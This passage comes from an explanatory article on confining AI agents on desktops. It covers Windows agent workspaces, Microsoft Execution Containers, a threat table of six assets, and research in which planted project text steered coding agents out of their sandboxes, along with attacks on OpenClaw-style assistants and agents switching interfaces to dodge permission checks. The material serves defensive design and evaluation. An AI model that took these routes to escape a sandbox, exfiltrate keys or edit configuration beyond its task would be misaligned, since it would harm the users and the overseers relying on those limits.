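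The workspace is a separate Windows session with its own desktop, where the agent runs under its own standard account, without administrator rights. The owner can keep using the computer, watch the agent's progress and take over. Windows records the agent's actions under that account, so an investigator can tell them apart from the owner's.

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), updated on 5 December 2025, describes an agent that can open only six folders within the owner's profile folder: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview, turning on the feature gave the agent permission to read and change files in all six. Later preview builds ask for the owner's consent, and each agent has a settings page where the owner can choose to always allow access, be asked every time or never allow it.

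Each choice applies to all six folders, so someone who wants an agent to sort Downloads apparently can't leave out Documents. These folders hold many of the files people most want to keep private, and one click on "always allow" gives the agent access to all of them. Keys elsewhere in the profile should stay out of reach even then. The workspace therefore protects a developer's keys better than the macOS privacy system does.

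The agent can also open folders that every account on the computer can use, and run applications installed for all users. To keep an application away from the agent, an owner can install it for particular users only. In the later builds, connectors registered with Windows also run inside the workspace by default.

As of December 2025, the workspace was a preview for people who test early versions of Windows. It was off by default, and only an administrator could turn it on, which enabled it for every user of the computer. Microsoft describes it as more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations. The preview still had some problems, such as Windows not sleeping during an active Copilot conversation and some company computers keeping leftover profiles from the agent's accounts.

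Microsoft also requires agents that integrate with Windows to carry a trusted digital signature, so that it can block malicious ones. This helps against an agent that an intruder brings in, but not against a steered agent, which already has a valid signature. The workspace does not restrict an agent that runs outside it, such as a coding agent that the owner starts in an ordinary command window.

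### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) lets developers build limits into such agents. Microsoft released a preview in June 2026 and made MXC generally available on Windows 11 in October, as eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026) reported. MXC is open source and also works on Linux and macOS, according to the explainer *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*.

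With MXC, a developer or administrator writes a policy that lists the files and network addresses a workload may use. MXC chooses a suitable container, and the operating system enforces the limits. The agent can't edit the policy, so it can't give itself more access.

Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent asked to update a website. The agent needs to change the site's code and may need to read the live server's configuration, but it shouldn't change the configuration. Without a limit, the agent may edit the configuration because that seems the quickest way to finish, and break the site. If a policy makes the configuration read-only, the edit fails whether it comes from the model, a plugin or code the model has just written. Read-only access doesn't stop the agent from sending the configuration elsewhere, so the policy also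 needs a strict list of addresses the agent can contact.

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) described several kinds of isolation under the same policy system. The table shows their status in June.

| Kind of isolation | What it separates | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | A program's access to files and network addresses, within the user's own session | Early preview, with GitHub Copilot CLI already using it |
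| Session isolation | The agent's account, desktop, clipboard and input from the user's | Early preview, without an interactive desktop at first |
| Micro-VM | The agent's work, in a small virtual machine | Planned |
| Linux containers | Linux tools, inside Windows' Linux environment | Planned |
| Windows 365 for Agents | The whole agent, on a PC in the cloud | Available, with MXC support planned |

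Process isolation suits coding agents because it is fast and lets the agent work where the developer works. Session isolation protects against different attacks, because an agent in its own session can't type into the owner's applications, read the clipboard or show a fake window on the owner's desktop. But the first release supported only sessions without an interactive desktop, so it was of little use to agents that work by clicking. In June, Microsoft's GitHub page for MXC still listed session isolation as experimental and process isolation as stable.

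Microsoft plans micro-VMs for riskier work, such as running code from strangers. The micro-VMs would put a hypervisor between the agent and the computer but use fewer resources than a full virtual machine. One reason Microsoft gives is that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes.

By June, OpenClaw could run on Windows inside MXC, and NVIDIA had built OpenShell, a package for running agents continuously, on top of MXC. Nous Research planned to use both for its Hermes agent. OpenAI and Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent, were also partners, but OpenAI described its work with Codex as exploration. In October, two management features were not yet available. One would use Microsoft Entra, an identity service, to distinguish an agent's activity from its user's. The other would let IT staff manage the containers on employees' computers through Agent 365, Microsoft's service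 for governing agents.

An agent's developer decides whether MXC contains only the code that the model generates or also the plugins, the tools, the harness or the entire agent. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes an agent that runs in the user's session while its tool calls and code can run in containers. Any tool the developer leaves outside the containers then has the user's full access, as the other tools do in a coding agent that sandboxes only its shell.

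### Six assets on a developer's laptop

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. A developer's laptop holds the source code of the current project, a key to the company's cloud account and a tax file. The developer is logged in to the company's webmail in a browser and to its chat application, and can log in to an internal server. The example rests on these assumptions:

- The agent has file tools, a shell and a web-fetching tool, but no screen control or connectors.
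- An outsider can make the agent request anything. No refusal, deny rule or approval prompt gets in the way.
- The laptop runs Windows or Linux, so no system like TCC protects the tax file.
- The cloud key is an ordinary, readable file. The browser and chat logins are encrypted, but an unrestricted program running as the developer can use them.
- The internal server accepts only connections from the company network that use the developer's SSH key.
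- The shell sandbox limits commands to the project folder and a few package sites. The file and web-fetching tools run outside it.
- The separate account and the virtual machine have access to the project and nothing else of the developer's. Only the virtual machine has a network allowlist.
- Every limit works as designed.

| Asset | Run as the user | Shell-only sandbox | Separate account | Virtual machine with allowlist |
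|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Read and send | Read and send | Read and send | Read, but send only to listed services |
| Cloud key | Read and send | Read and send | Neither | Neither |
| Browser session | Read and send | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Tax file | Read and send | Read and send | Neither | Neither |
| Company chat | Read and send | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Internal server | Read and send | Neither | Neither | Neither |

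The shell-only sandbox protects three of the six assets, but that count overstates its value. The outsider can use the stolen cloud key from another computer, where the laptop's limits don't apply, to reach whatever the key opens. The file tools can also read the SSH key, although the outsider would need a way into the company network to use it. If the agent also had screen control outside the sandbox, it could operate the logged-in browser and chat application, and only the internal server would remain protected.

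The separate account protects everything except the source code, which the agent needs for its work. On Windows, this protection depends on how the owner answers the consent dialog. If the tax file is in Documents and the owner has chosen "always allow", the agent can read it and send it out.

The virtual machine does better than the separate account in the table only because of its network allowlist. A separate account with the same allowlist would give the same results. A virtual machine is also harder to break out of than a separate account, but the table doesn't reflect this because it assumes that every limit holds.

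The table also leaves out what the developer loses. An agent in the virtual machine can't look up a decision in the company chat, check a log on the internal server or publish software to the cloud. If the developer copies the cloud key into the virtual machine so that the agent can publish, the agent can once again read it. A key that works for one hour and can update only one application would expose much less.

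### When trusted programs act on the agent's files

In July 2026, Pillar Security showed that a sandbox can work as designed and still fail to contain an agent. It found seven flaws affecting Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

Typically, the agent stayed inside the sandbox and wrote a file in the project folder, where it was allowed to write. A trusted program outside the sandbox, such as a code editor extension, later read the file and acted on it with the developer's full rights. This is the confused deputy problem again, with the editor as the deputy. The attack required the developer to work on a project containing text planted by the outsider, and the agent to follow that text. The altered file remains as a trace, but the endpoint record may list the editor, rather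 than the agent, as the program that acted.

Some sandboxes were also flawed because their lists of dangerous actions to block didn't keep up with changes in the operating system. Another product approved certain commands by name without checking what they would do in that case. One flaw affected Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI because all three could contact a powerful background service outside the sandbox.

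Cursor fixed a flaw involving project settings in version 3.0.0. OpenAI fixed the flaw in Codex's list of safe commands and paid the researchers a reward. Google accepted two findings in Antigravity as valid, but lowered their severity because it considered them hard to exploit, and didn't patch them. Pillar Security objects that the attack only requires a developer to trust a malicious project. The model must also follow the planted text, which supports Google's view, but developers often open other people's projects.

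A virtual machine has the same weakness if the developer shares the project folder with it and opens the results in an editor on the laptop. The developer can reduce the risk by running the editor inside the virtual machine or by making settings files read-only for the agent. Both are less convenient, and the second protects only the files that the developer knows another program will act on.

### Treating the model as an untrusted user

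In May 2026, Pirch and colleagues proposed building more of this protection into the agent itself. An operating system is supposed to stay secure even if one of its users falls for a trick or installs something malicious. They argue that a harness should likewise treat the model as an untrusted user and check every request it makes in a way the model can't influence.

Each tool would then receive only the data it needs instead of sharing one long conversation with all the others. Skills would declare their permissions in advance, as phone apps do, so that a weather skill couldn't read private email. A skill couldn't replace a trusted tool with its own version, and the agent couldn't rewrite its own logs. Pirch and colleagues warn that the permissions would have to be specific and easy to understand, or approval fatigue would undermine them.

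Researchers tried 16 attacks on OpenClaw and three similar assistants to find out where current agents fall short. Eleven attacks came from someone who could send the agent messages, and five used a malicious skill. Before each attempt, the researchers restored the agent's virtual machine to a clean state. A monitor in the system core recorded whether the forbidden action occurred, so the result didn't depend on what the agent reported. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

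| Agent | Design | Successful attacks, of those that applied | Successful attacks on sandboxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Broad, general-purpose assistant | 16 of 16 | 5 of 5 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a container | 11 of 16 | 1 of 5 |
| IronClaw | Rewrite designed for security | 7 of 12 | 1 of 5 |
| Nanobot | Small program, with its Linux sandbox turned on | 7 of 15 | 0 of 5 |

The most useful comparison is between OpenClaw and NemoClaw, which runs the same assistant inside a container with a network filter. The container and filter stopped five attacks, including attempts to collect credentials and change the agent's configuration. They didn't stop attacks that took place entirely within the assistant, such as reading another user's conversation or tampering with the agent's memory. A container can protect the computer from the agent, but it doesn't separate the different kinds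 of data the agent already holds.

Nanobot did as well as the assistant designed for security, but only after the researchers turned on its sandbox, which is off by default. Some of the attacks matter only when several people share an agent, which is less common on a personal laptop.

The main tests used one open model, Qwen 3.5. When Pirch and colleagues repeated the attacks on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, most still worked, though some had to be reworded. This supports their view that the weakness comes from how developers build the agents. But Pirch and colleagues compared existing agents, so their tests can't show how well an agent with all the proposed protections would resist attack, or how much slower it would be. They also left out coding agents, which they consider more tightly controlled.

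### One permission for every route

An agent can often do the same thing in several ways. Suppose a company lets an agent give colleagues read access to one code project. The company has put a check on the dialog box for sharing projects, but a command reaches the same records without it. An agent that can't share a second project through the dialog can use the command instead. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, propose a way to apply one decision to the screen, commands, scripts, programming interfaces and MCP servers. It works in four steps:

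1. The company lists every route by which an agent can cause a particular effect, such as sharing a project.
2. When the agent makes a request, software translates the click, command or connector call into a standard description of the effect, including who is acting, on what, and who will receive the result.
3. The company's policy judges that description without regard to the route. If it allows the action, the agent gets a single-use ticket for that route.
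4. Just before the action takes effect, a second check confirms that the request, the permission and the target haven't changed. The application then returns a receipt.

The ticket works for only one route because a command and a dialog may fill in missing details differently. If the agent switches routes, the system cancels the ticket and makes it apply again. The system also tracks what the agent has read. If the agent opens a confidential document through the screen and then tries to send its contents to an outsider through an MCP server, the system treats the two steps together as a disclosure, even if each would be allowed alone.

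Zhu and Wang built a model of this system with 12 kinds of effect and five interfaces, which makes 60 routes. They ran 1,732 scenarios through it and then worked out how simpler controls would have handled them. In 1,156 of the scenarios, the correct decision was to refuse the final action.

| Control | Scenarios handled correctly | Actions correctly refused |
|---|---|---|
| A check on one interface | 576 of 1,732 (33%) | 96 of 1,156 (8%) |
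| The same policy on every interface | 1,440 of 1,732 (83%) | 960 of 1,156 (83%) |
| The full system | 1,732 of 1,732 (100%) | 1,156 of 1,156 (100%) |

The 33% overstates how well a check on one interface works, because 480 of its 576 correct results were permitted actions that it let through. Applying the same policy everywhere brings most of the improvement. The remaining failures came from targets that changed after approval, tickets used on the wrong route and harmful combinations of permitted steps.

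The 100% result shows only that the design follows its own rules. It may not stop every real attack, because Zhu and Wang wrote the scenarios from the same definitions as the system and the requests were neatly structured data. A working product would have to interpret real clicks and commands correctly, which is harder. It would also refuse some legitimate actions. For example, if a colleague edited a document between the approval and the final check, the agent would have to request approval again.

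The guarantee covers only the routes on the company's list, and the company has to update the list whenever a route changes. On an ordinary laptop, an agent with a shell can write a new program at any time, so a complete list is probably impossible. Starting with a single business application is more realistic, because its developers can find every way to change a record and put the final check next to the database.
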